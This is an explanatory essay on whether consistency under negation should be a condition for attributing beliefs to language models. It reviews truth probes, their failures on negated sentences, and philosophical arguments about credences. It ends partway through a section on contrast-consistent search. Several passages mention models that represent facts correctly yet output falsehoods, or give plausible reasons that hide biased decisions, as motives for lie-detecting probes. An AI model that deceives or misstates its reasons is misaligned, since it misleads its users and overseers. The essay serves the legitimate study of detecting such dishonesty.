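# Should consistency under negation be required before attributing beliefs to language models?

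## Why negation became a test of whether models believe things

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A truth probe is a second, much smaller program that uses the numbers inside the model to label the sentence the model has just processed as true or false. Suppose a probe correctly labels thousands of sentences, including "The earth orbits the sun", but also labels "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. Its success on the thousands of sentences could suggest that it has found what the model believes, but a person who accepted both sentences about the earth would seem not to have understood the word "doesn't".

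The negation test comes from the work of two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann. Their *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) turned lists of plain facts into lists of their negations, and found that probes that scored well on the plain sentences did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on the negated ones. Negation has since become a routine check. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of one model to accept different descriptions of the world, and confirmed that negating the claims moved its probe's readings the other way in all 12 cases it could test.

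What a failed check shows about the model is much less clear, and the answer depends partly on how models and probes work.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then recomputes. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations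 in LLMs*). To produce longer text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Because information only flows forward, it matters where in the sentence one looks. At the word "earth" in "The earth orbits the sun", the model has not yet processed "sun", so the activation there cannot reflect whether the whole sentence is true. The activation at "sun" can draw on every earlier word, including a "doesn't" if there is one. This is why researchers usually read the last token. (Levinstein and Herrmann tried both the full stop and the word before it, and it made little difference.)

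Choosing the layer involves more trial and error. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used a 32-layer Facebook model in which each activation is 4,096 numbers long. They expected layers near the input to process low-level features of the text and the last layer mainly to predict the next token. Their average accuracy was highest at the 20th layer, at 71%, compared with 64% at the last layer.

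### Training a probe and keeping score

The linear classifier probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who wanted to see what the individual layers of a neural network contribute. To build one for truth, researchers collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, run each through the model, and save the last token's activation with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe never receives the sentence itself. In the simplest version it multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

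p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false sentences separate along it. Azaria and Mitchell used the same procedure with a somewhat larger probe, a small neural network.

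A good score on the training sentences would prove little, since the probe might only have learned which cities lie in which countries. So Azaria and Mitchell put together 6,084 statements on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts). They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, because knowing about cities doesn't help with chemical elements. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The Facebook model averaged about 54% when given the statements directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

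Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so many researchers instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true sentences 0.45 and 0.30, and two false ones 0.35 and 0.10. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.5, though, the probe calls all four sentences false, and its accuracy is 50%.

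An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so swapping the labels beats chance, according to Google's online lesson *Classification*. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on negated sentences is picking up something closely tied to their truth but ranks the sentences in reverse, which is a different fault from picking up nothing.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could itself create the pattern it detects. They gave a model random weights, which removes everything it learned in training. On statements about animals, probes reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomized model and 1.0 on the trained one. The information is therefore in the trained model, but this result doesn't show that it is about truth as such.

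Azaria and Mitchell's statements covered six topics, but hardly any contained a negation. Testing a probe on a held-out topic therefore could not show whether it had found "true" or, to take one of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, "true and contains no negation", because the two are equivalent on affirmative sentences. Negating the sentences separates them. The facts stay the same and the wording barely changes, but the correct label flips. The model needs no new knowledge, so a failure is hard to blame on ignorance.

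Levinstein and Herrmann also had a theoretical reason to think negation was a natural place to start checking whether a model has anything like degrees of belief. Formal theories of belief assign these degrees to a statement and its negation together. The general requirement that attitudes to a statement and to its negation fit together is called negation consistency.

### What attributing a belief adds

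If a model believes that the earth orbits the sun, it takes that sentence to be true, and this shapes what it does across many situations, such as how it answers related questions and what it infers. Containing or producing the sentence is not enough, since an encyclopedia contains it too. Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires only the right pattern of behaviour (interpretationism) or also an inner state with the right content and role (representationalism).

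One reason to attribute beliefs to language models is that it can help predict their responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient has chronic kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then used some of the responses to infer a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is a practical argument for attributing beliefs, whatever one thinks of the philosophical standing of doing so, because one number can replace a long list of separate habits.

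Another reason to look inside models is to explain their decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. The reasons may sound fine even when the recommendation is based on a candidate's race or gender, and detecting this would require some access to what the model represents internally.

Many researchers first turned to probes to tell lies from errors. A model that gives a false answer may have the facts wrong, or it may represent them correctly and output something else. Better information would address the first problem, but the second requires some way of stopping the model from misleading people. Role-play shows the gap between what a model represents and what it says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model trained to speak as historical characters,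 which took on the character's identity in 98% of checks. For falsehoods the characters would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in a light-carrying ether, the probe's reading rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand, and they acknowledge that their probe may track something related, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. If it does, comparing the model's output with its "beliefs" is much less informative. A probe that fails on negated sentences is therefore a problem for the whole approach.

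### Probe, representation and answer

A failure on a negation test can come from the probe, the model's internal representation of the sentence, or the model's answers. People often conflate these.

If a probe has learned to detect "true and contains no negation", it will label every negated sentence false, however well the model itself handles negation. This error is in the probe. The model may still mark true negated sentences quite reliably, along a direction that the probe's training data did not lead it to find.

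The representation can also be at fault. A model might process "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" much as it processes the affirmative sentence, without combining "doesn't" with the rest. Bao and colleagues think something like this explains many failures. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, using models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six topics with the weakest models and succeeded on all six with the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Because the types of probe stayed the same, the researchers attributed the inconsistency to the models. The trend is suggestive, but "success" meant only an AUROC above 0.5, and a weaker model might still store the truth of negated sentences somewhere that a probe trained on affirmative ones would miss. Since a representation can only be inspected with some instrument, a failed reading alone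 doesn't show whether the probe or the representation is at fault.

A model can give a wrong answer even when much of the processing behind it works. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes completed with "bird". Given two candidate answers to compare, the models preferred the right one on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted the balance towards the right answer, though often not far enough. The researchers traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that commonly go with the prompt. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to about two thirds. A third of the answers were still wrong, so this doesn't prove that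 the rest of the processing is sound.

A model's direct answer can also be right when the probe is wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct answers on three sets of questions, and on two of them this happened nearly as often as the opposite. They also warn that any probe may detect a feature the model doesn't use or miss one it has. A model could answer negated questions perfectly by working out the affirmative answer and swapping "yes" for "no", without any activation that marks the negated sentence itself as true or false.

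### The objection that models only predict text

Some critics think it is a mistake even to ask whether language models believe things. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, hold that a language model strings together word sequences according to how they combine in its training text, with no model of the world and no intention to communicate. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model only predicts sequences, so it has no notion of truth or falsehood and does not really know anything.

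Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about the companies she buys, because she needs them to make that profit. In the same way, a system trained only to predict text may track truth because doing so improves its predictions. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, someone who writes "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to add that this is an old misconception, while someone who writes "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that registers which sentence is false will predict both continuations better.

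The reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this, and treat whether models do have them as largely an empirical matter. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) still contains a version of the objection, on which any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens, because that is what its training rewards. But this is again an inference from what a system is trained to do to what it must represent in order to do it. Shanahan is less sceptical than his most quoted sentence suggests. He wrote in 2022 that systems built on language models might in principle deserve to be described as having beliefs, and in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he rejects the reading on which they are just next-token predictors and therefore cannot have them. He finds the word "belief" more fitting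 as such systems gain sight, tools and bodies.

The question of negation doesn't require settling whether predicting text rules out belief. If it does, a model that handled "not" flawlessly would still have no beliefs, and failures with the word would be no further evidence against its having them. Negation failures are therefore evidence about belief only for someone who hasn't ruled it out from the start.

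## What consistency under negation demands

Someone who sincerely says both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" has made a mistake. They may hold contradictory beliefs, their degrees of confidence in the two statements may not sum to one, or they may not understand the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found another kind of failure in the readings they took from a model using probes. These failures violate different versions of negation consistency, and a system can satisfy some versions while violating others.

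### Five versions

The most familiar version rules out contradictory beliefs. Writing B(p) for "the agent believes p", and not-p for the negation of p:

never both B(p) and B(not-p)

A person who believes both sentences about Paris violates this. A person who has never heard of Paris does not, since they believe neither.

Another version links disbelief to negation. To disbelieve p, written D(p), is to reject it as false, which is more than not believing it:

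D(p) if and only if B(not-p)

Someone who rejects "Paris is in Spain" but won't accept "Paris is not in Spain" breaks this rule. Someone who has never considered the matter complies, because they neither disbelieve the first claim nor believe the second. In English, it is easy to miss the difference between disbelieving a claim and merely not believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains that people usually hear "I don't believe it will rain" as "I believe it won't rain" because they assume the speaker has made up their mind.

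The version for credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, is an equation:

c(p) + c(not-p) = 1

An agent with a credence of 0.9 that Paris is in France should have a credence of 0.1 that it isn't. This requirement applies only if the agent has both credences. Having no opinion differs from having a credence of 0.5, which is a definite opinion that the two possibilities are equally likely.

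Then there is a version for measurements. If a probe gives a sentence the reading m, between 0 and 1, its readings for a sentence and its negation should be mirror images:

m(p) + m(not-p) = 1

Consistency under negation requires a model's readings for a sentence and its negation to sum to 1. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 meet this requirement, and readings of 0.9 and 0.85 don't. If a measurement shows that a model strongly believes Paris is in France, Herrmann and Levinstein want to be able to conclude that it strongly disbelieves the negation. Contrast-consistent search, a probing method, trains its probes towards readings that sum to 1. The requirement covers only sentences that somebody has tested.

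The last version concerns whether a system can have attitudes to negated contents at all. If A(p) means that it has some attitude to p, such as a belief or a credence:

if A(p), then A(not-p) is possible

A list that can store only affirmative facts does not meet the requirement of consistency under negation. It could include "Paris is in France" but never "Paris is not in Spain". It would also never contain a sentence together with its negation, so a system may avoid contradiction only because it cannot handle negation at all. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a broader property they call richness, which requires a measure of belief to work also on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

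For most of its proofs, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) makes the stronger assumption that an agent with an attitude to p actually has one to not-p. Even that at most doubles the number of opinions, because not-not-p is equivalent to p in classical logic. Requiring agents to believe everything that follows from their beliefs is far more demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* points out, anyone who believed they were wearing blue socks would also have to believe "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly" and infinitely many other useless things. None of the five versions requires an opinion on everything.

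The versions of consistency under negation for beliefs and for credences are connected if believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold. With a threshold of at least 0.5, an agent whose credences in p and not-p sum to one can't believe both, because two numbers above 0.5 add up to more than one. But an agent can avoid contradictory beliefs even if its credences don't sum to one. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent with credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p believes neither, so a test that only records firm beliefs would miss that its credences sum to 1.2.

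### Why the credences should sum to one

Someone who believes both p and not-p would do better to believe neither, provided that a false belief counts against them more than a true one counts in their favor. That assumption is plausible for anyone who cares about avoiding error. Suppose a true belief scores one point, a false belief scores minus two, and suspending judgment scores zero. Someone who believes both p and not-p has exactly one true belief and one false one, so they score minus one whatever the facts are, while someone who believes neither scores zero.

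The oldest argument for consistency under negation in credences uses bets. Suppose an agent has c(p) = 0.7 and c(not-p) = 0.5, and its credences set the prices it considers fair. It will pay 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if p is true, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if p is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the agent spends 1.20 to get back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not p is true. If its credences summed to less than one, a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit by buying the bets from the agent instead of selling them.

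Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One objection is that the agent can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that the same credences would guarantee a profit if someone offered the bets in the other direction, so losing money can't be the whole problem. A better reading is that the agent values the same thing inconsistently, pricing a guaranteed return of 1 at 1.20. The argument is harder to apply to language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could.

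An argument from accuracy does without money. If the aim is truth, the ideal credence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one, and a standard measure of error is the squared distance from that ideal, added up over the statements. If p is true, credences of 0.7 and 0.5 have an error of (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces it to 0.32, and there is a reduction if p is false as well:

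| Credences in p and not-p | Error if p is true | Error if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

So the agent can know that 0.6 and 0.4 are more accurate without knowing anything about p. The same is true for any pair of credences that doesn't sum to one. If the sum is off by *e*, shifting each credence by *e*/2 to bring the sum to one lowers the error by *e*²/2, whether p is true or false. Here *e* is 0.2, so the error falls by 0.02. Credences that already sum to one can't be improved this way, because any change that lowers the error in one case raises it in the other.

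The gain is small, though. If p is true, credences of 0.99 in p and 0.10 in its negation violate the equation but have an error of about 0.01, while consistent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.5. A slightly inconsistent system can therefore be much more accurate than a consistent one. This matters if we attribute beliefs to a system to explain its success.

### The lottery and the preface

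Consistency under negation is a much weaker requirement than consistency among all of one's beliefs. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent believes any statement to which it gives a credence above 0.95. Its credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.99, so for each ticket, it believes that ticket will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, because one ticket must win. Yet the agent never believes both a statement and its negation, because its credence that any particular ticket will win is 0.01, and the two credences for each ticket sum to one.

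The scoring used above shows why this is tolerable. With one point for a true belief and minus two for a false one, the agent's 99 true beliefs and one false belief are certain to score 97 points, while giving them all up would score zero. Believing both p and not-p always loses points, but believing 100 statements that can't all be true may gain many.

The preface paradox illustrates the same point with ordinary research. An author has checked all 500 claims in a book and is 99% sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is above 99%, so the author should also believe that the book contains a mistake, as authors often admit in prefaces. These beliefs are jointly inconsistent, but they include an outright contradiction only if the author also believes the conjunction of all 500 claims, which a sensible author doesn't. Makinson (2012) concludes in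 *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that joining conclusions together in this way is unreliable and that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

If belief required total consistency, careful authors would have no beliefs about their own subjects, because they believe each claim they make but also expect some of their claims to be wrong. This is a good objection to requiring total consistency, but it doesn't apply to requiring consistency between p and not-p.

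### When adding "not" doesn't negate a sentence

All five versions concern logical negation, which makes true statements false and false statements true. Inserting "not" into an English sentence doesn't always do this, so a model that appears to fail on a sentence and its "not" version may have made no mistake.

One difficulty is that the scope of a negation can be ambiguous. "All planets have moons" is false, because Mercury and Venus have none. "All planets don't have moons" can mean that not all of them do, which is true, or that none of them does, which is also false. Only the first reading is the logical negation. Sentences without "all" can be just as difficult. "Mammals don't lay eggs" sounds like a claim about every kind of mammal, but the platypus lays eggs.

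Opposites cause a similar problem. "Chris is happy" and "Chris is unhappy" can't both be true, but both are false if Chris feels neither way. Logicians call such statements contraries. A test that produced "negations" by swapping adjectives for their opposites would wrongly require the credences to sum to one. Writing "not happy" is safer, but people often use it to mean "rather unhappy".

With vague words, even a proper "not" may leave some cases in between. People often agree that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, and some also agree that he is both. A person who rejects both "He is bald" and "He is not bald" violates the rule linking disbelief to negation, but it is far from clear that they have misunderstood anything.

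Finally, a sentence may presuppose something false. France has no king, so it is unclear how a model should judge "The king of France is not bald." Bertrand Russell thought the sentence was ambiguous. It is false if it means that there is a king and he is not bald, but true if it only denies that there is a bald king. Gottlob Frege and Peter Strawson held that the sentence presupposes that there is a king, and that neither it nor "The king of France is bald" is true.

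The best test sentences therefore have a subject that exists and a predicate with sharp boundaries, as in "The earth orbits the sun". Putting "It is not the case that" in front of a sentence removes most of the remaining ambiguity. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, languages almost never express negation this way, so a model may do poorly on such sentences simply because they are unusual.

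### Condition, norm and check

If the sentences are good and a model still fails, the conclusion depends on what the requirement is for. It might be a condition for having beliefs, so that a system that fails has none. It might be a norm that believers ought to meet and sometimes don't. Or it might be a check on a measuring instrument.

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, treat consistency under negation as a condition for having beliefs. They cite earlier findings that language models produced inconsistent text and mishandled negation, and conclude that the pre-trained models of the time were not believers. (Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.) If consistency were instead a norm that believers ought to meet but can violate, the same failures would show at most that the models were irrational.

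Some sensitivity to negation could be a condition for having beliefs, while full consistency remains a norm. The rules of chess work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with traffic laws. A driver who ignores traffic laws is still driving, but someone who keeps ignoring the rules of chess, even after others object, is no longer playing chess. Some philosophers think that logic is to thought what those rules are to chess. But a player who makes an illegal move by mistake is still playing chess, provided they are disposed to take it back when someone points it out.

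Consistency under negation can also be required of the instrument used to measure a model's beliefs. Bathroom scales that show a different weight when you turn around are faulty, whatever you weigh. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein want a measure of belief to give the same result when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. Such checks don't require knowing whether the sentence is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a probe outputs probabilities, those for "even" and "not even" should still add up to 1.

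The comparison with scales fails when the believer is inconsistent. If a model's credences in p and not-p are 0.7 and 0.5, an accurate probe will report those numbers and so fail the check. Any probe can be made to pass by averaging its reading for p with one minus its reading for not-p, and its reading for not-p with one minus its reading for p. In this example, the adjusted readings are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to one and hide the model's inconsistency. Passing the check also doesn't show that a probe measures belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties are consistent under negation, such as being true in one particular possible world other than ours.

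### Do norms of belief apply to language models?

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give the fullest defence of treating consistency as a norm for models. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

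They argue that which of these a model could be depends on whether it has states that should be judged by whether they are true. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but there is nothing defective about imagining it. In a model that has only been through pre-training, an internal state is good if it helps predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world could be a good one. Even if such a model represents the world, then, its representations aren't beliefs. Nor is there any reason for them to be consistent, since the text they help to predict is full of contradictions.

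Further training can change this. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the ratings reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's internal states can acquire truth as their standard and become beliefs. Training the model on text chosen for its truth, or connecting it to a camera, might have the same effect. Contradictory beliefs then fall short of the standard, because at least one of them must be false, and the accuracy argument applies to the model's credences as it does to a person's.

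To say what those credences are, they use the model's probabilities for its next words after the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no together:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 when asked about p, with the rest going to evasive replies. On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Asked about not-p, it gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.5, for a credence of 0.375. The two credences sum to 1.125 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend their definition to allow this. They hold that rational believers agree with not-p as strongly as they disagree with p, but that a model can have credences without doing so. They count a mismatch as "a strike against the rationality of these models". Their method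 measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it wouldn't work on a model that lies.

One weakness of the account is that human raters reward what they think is true, which isn't always true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Also, if the argument about pre-training assumes that the purpose of a process sets the standard for everything it produces, it implies that truth isn't the standard for human beliefs either. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. If human states can still have truth as their standard, it is unclear why states shaped by predicting text could not. Hofweber and colleagues reply in part that people learn from a world without contradictions, while models learn from contradictory text. But people also learn a great deal from contradictory testimony, and they are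 still expected not to believe both sides.

Their distinction does show that only a believer can break a norm of belief. Anyone who calls a model irrational for accepting both p and not-p has already granted that it has beliefs, and can't use the same failure to show that it has none. But this doesn't establish that any particular model has beliefs. A toaster with lights labelled "p" and "not-p" breaks no norm when both are on. Telling an irrational believer from such a toaster takes other evidence, such as whether the state in question guides what the system does. And if belief requires some consistency, as Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought, then a model that fails badly enough has no beliefs and so breaks no norm of belief.

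An inconsistency may be hard to interpret even in a model that has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues note that a model trained on contradictory text and then tuned for truthfulness faces two conflicting requirements, so an inconsistency might mean that it has learned its training text well. In related experiments, a group including all four of them trained a model from scratch on text with a controlled amount of incoherence, and the model's probabilities tracked that amount. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, although the result would also fit a model that simply copies the statistics of its data.

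Betz and Richardson's experiments suggest that contradictory text isn't the only cause of inconsistency. They trained small models on consistent texts in an artificial language that could only state how 200 objects are ordered, but the models' credences were still inconsistent. One explanation they mention comes from voting theory, where a majority view can be inconsistent even when each voter's views are consistent. When the models then trained on texts they had generated, their credences gradually became more consistent.

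### Perfect, approximate and possible consistency

Perfect consistency would mean that credences in p and not-p always sum to one and that beliefs never contradict each other. Requiring this for belief would be too strict, since people would fail too. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate consistency and set no cutoff. In their view, the more consistent a representation is, other things being equal, the more sense it makes to treat it as belief-like.

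A natural measure of inconsistency is how far the credences in a statement and its negation are from summing to one, which is 0.2 in the betting example. An average over many statements should use the absolute size of each error, because otherwise a model whose sums were 0.4 too high on half the statements and 0.4 too low on the other half would get a perfect score. A low score is not enough by itself, since a model that gave every statement a credence of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

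Merely possible consistency is weaker still. It requires only that a thinker be able to recognise a contradiction and correct it, perhaps with some prompting, whatever they currently believe. The chess player who makes an illegal move still counts as playing chess because of this disposition. Similarly, someone might accept p on Monday and not-p on Friday, but withdraw one of them as soon as a friend mentions both. Most negation tests can't detect this ability in a model because they use contrast pairs, which present a statement and its negation to the model separately. While the model processes one sentence, it has no access to how it processed the other, so it has no opportunity to notice the conflict.

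## How truth probes fail on negated sentences

One early method for reading truth from a model's activations trains a probe on sentences that people have labelled true or false. Another early method uses no labels and trains the probe to give consistent readings on contrast pairs. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested both on plain negated sentences, and neither method worked.

### A probe trained on labelled sentences

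Azaria and Mitchell needed thousands of sentences with undisputed true or false labels, and neither of their methods for making false sentences required the word "not". They built most of the sentences from tables. The row for hydrogen in a table of chemical elements gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gave the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They also asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and then for the opposite of each, which produced falsehoods such as "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density".

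Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. To check that it could not just memorise its training sentences, they retrained it with randomly shuffled labels. It then fitted only 62.5% of those sentences, compared with 86.4% under the real labels. So some pattern in the activations separated the true statements from the false ones, but that pattern was not necessarily truth. The kind of sentence also seemed to matter. On 245 statements that the Facebook model had written, accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer.

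Azaria and Mitchell tested two negated sentences in a short list of extra examples. Their probe gave 0.03 to "Humans don't need water" and 0.08 to "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both low scores are correct because both sentences are false, but a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well. Negated sentences that are true would distinguish such a probe from one that handles negation correctly.

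Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, Meta's 60-layer model, and trained separate probes on layers 60, 56 and 52. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the training data and in each case kept the best of ten probes, which if anything makes the method look better than it is. For the test, they negated some of the statements about science and about companies, so that roughly half of the new sentences were true.

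For the harder test, the probes were trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. For the easier test, their training data also included the affirmative originals of the test sentences and negated sentences about a different topic. For example, when the probes were tested on negated science sentences, their training data included 550 negated sentences about companies.

| Test sentences | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
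|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Science, negated (harder test) | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Science, negated (easier test) | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated (harder test) | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated (easier test) | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

In the harder test, five of the six probes did worse than a coin. This is odd if they had learned to detect "true and contains no negation", because such a probe would call every negated sentence false and get about half of them right. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would do much worse. It would give each negated sentence the label of the affirmative original, turning an accuracy of 82% into one of 18%. The science scores of 37% to 41% lie between the two, so neither description fits on its own. (Later work suggests that models encode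 truth and polarity together, which would help to explain the mixture.)

Failure on the easier test may be weaker evidence against the probes than it looks. Their training data included the same facts in affirmative form and 550 negated sentences, but those negated sentences made up only about 3% of the data. A probe could get nearly all of them wrong and still fit the rest very well. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more negated examples would produce better probes.

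Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers may also have hurt their probes' performance. They used late layers because they expected a model to evaluate a sentence's truth only after processing its grammar and vocabulary. But Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layer 20 of one 32-layer model and layer 16 of another, and Bao and colleagues later chose layer 33 of a much larger Llama model because true and false statements were furthest apart there. A reader of Levinstein and Herrmann's work reported that the best probe on an 80-layer model was at layer 22. Probes halfway through LLaMA 30b might have done better on negated sentences, but nobody in this exchange tested them.

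### What labels cannot rule out

More negated training data would fix the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain, because a probe could still learn a feature that only coincides with truth in its training sentences. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. The usual remedy is to add pictures of cows on beaches. This is harder to do for truth, because people have to label the training sentences correctly. That excludes sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and any sentence whose truth nobody knows.

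In the remaining sentences, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed", and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these would have scored well on the original data. Researchers can break some of these coincidences with negated sentences, which separate "true" from "true and contains no negation", and with popular misconceptions, which separate "true" from "commonly believed". But whoever writes the labels must have some way of knowing the answer, so truth in labeled data will always coincide with "true, and people can find out that it is true". A lie detector would be most useful for sentences whose truth people have no way to check.

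This argument shows that a high score can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, but not that any given probe has missed it. Every classifier trained on examples is open to the same doubt, and truth might be the easiest of these properties to find in the activations. The negation results are stronger evidence than the argument because they show that some probes did learn something else. More recently, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from tests on 16 models, in which probes built to sort statements into true and false often confidently assigned one of those labels to statements that were neither.

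Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a partial solution to the shortage of labels. Researchers could tell a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and that someone draws a ball at random. The correct label for "The ball drawn is purple" is then 0.4, even though nobody knows whether the statement is true. Researchers could write as many such statements as they need, but all of them would be about made-up games of chance.

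### Contrast-consistent search

A method that needed no labels would avoid the difficulty. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were worried about models that learn things their human trainers can't check. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features of a model's activations share, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

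CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. Each question yields a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS runs both texts through the model and saves the last token's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this uninteresting difference, a step called normalisation subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

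They then train a probe on the normalised activations, adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the probe gives the "Yes" text the reading p⁺ and the "No" text the reading p⁻, the loss for the pair is the sum of two parts:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

| Readings p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
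| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The consistency loss keeps the probe from scoring both texts as false. A probe that always output 0.5 would still have zero consistency loss, but the confidence loss rules that out. Together the two losses favour a reading near 1 for one text and near 0 for the other. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, this means the readings can't be the model's credences. Even if a model were only 60% sure of something, a probe could lower its loss by moving its reading from 0.6 to 0.99.

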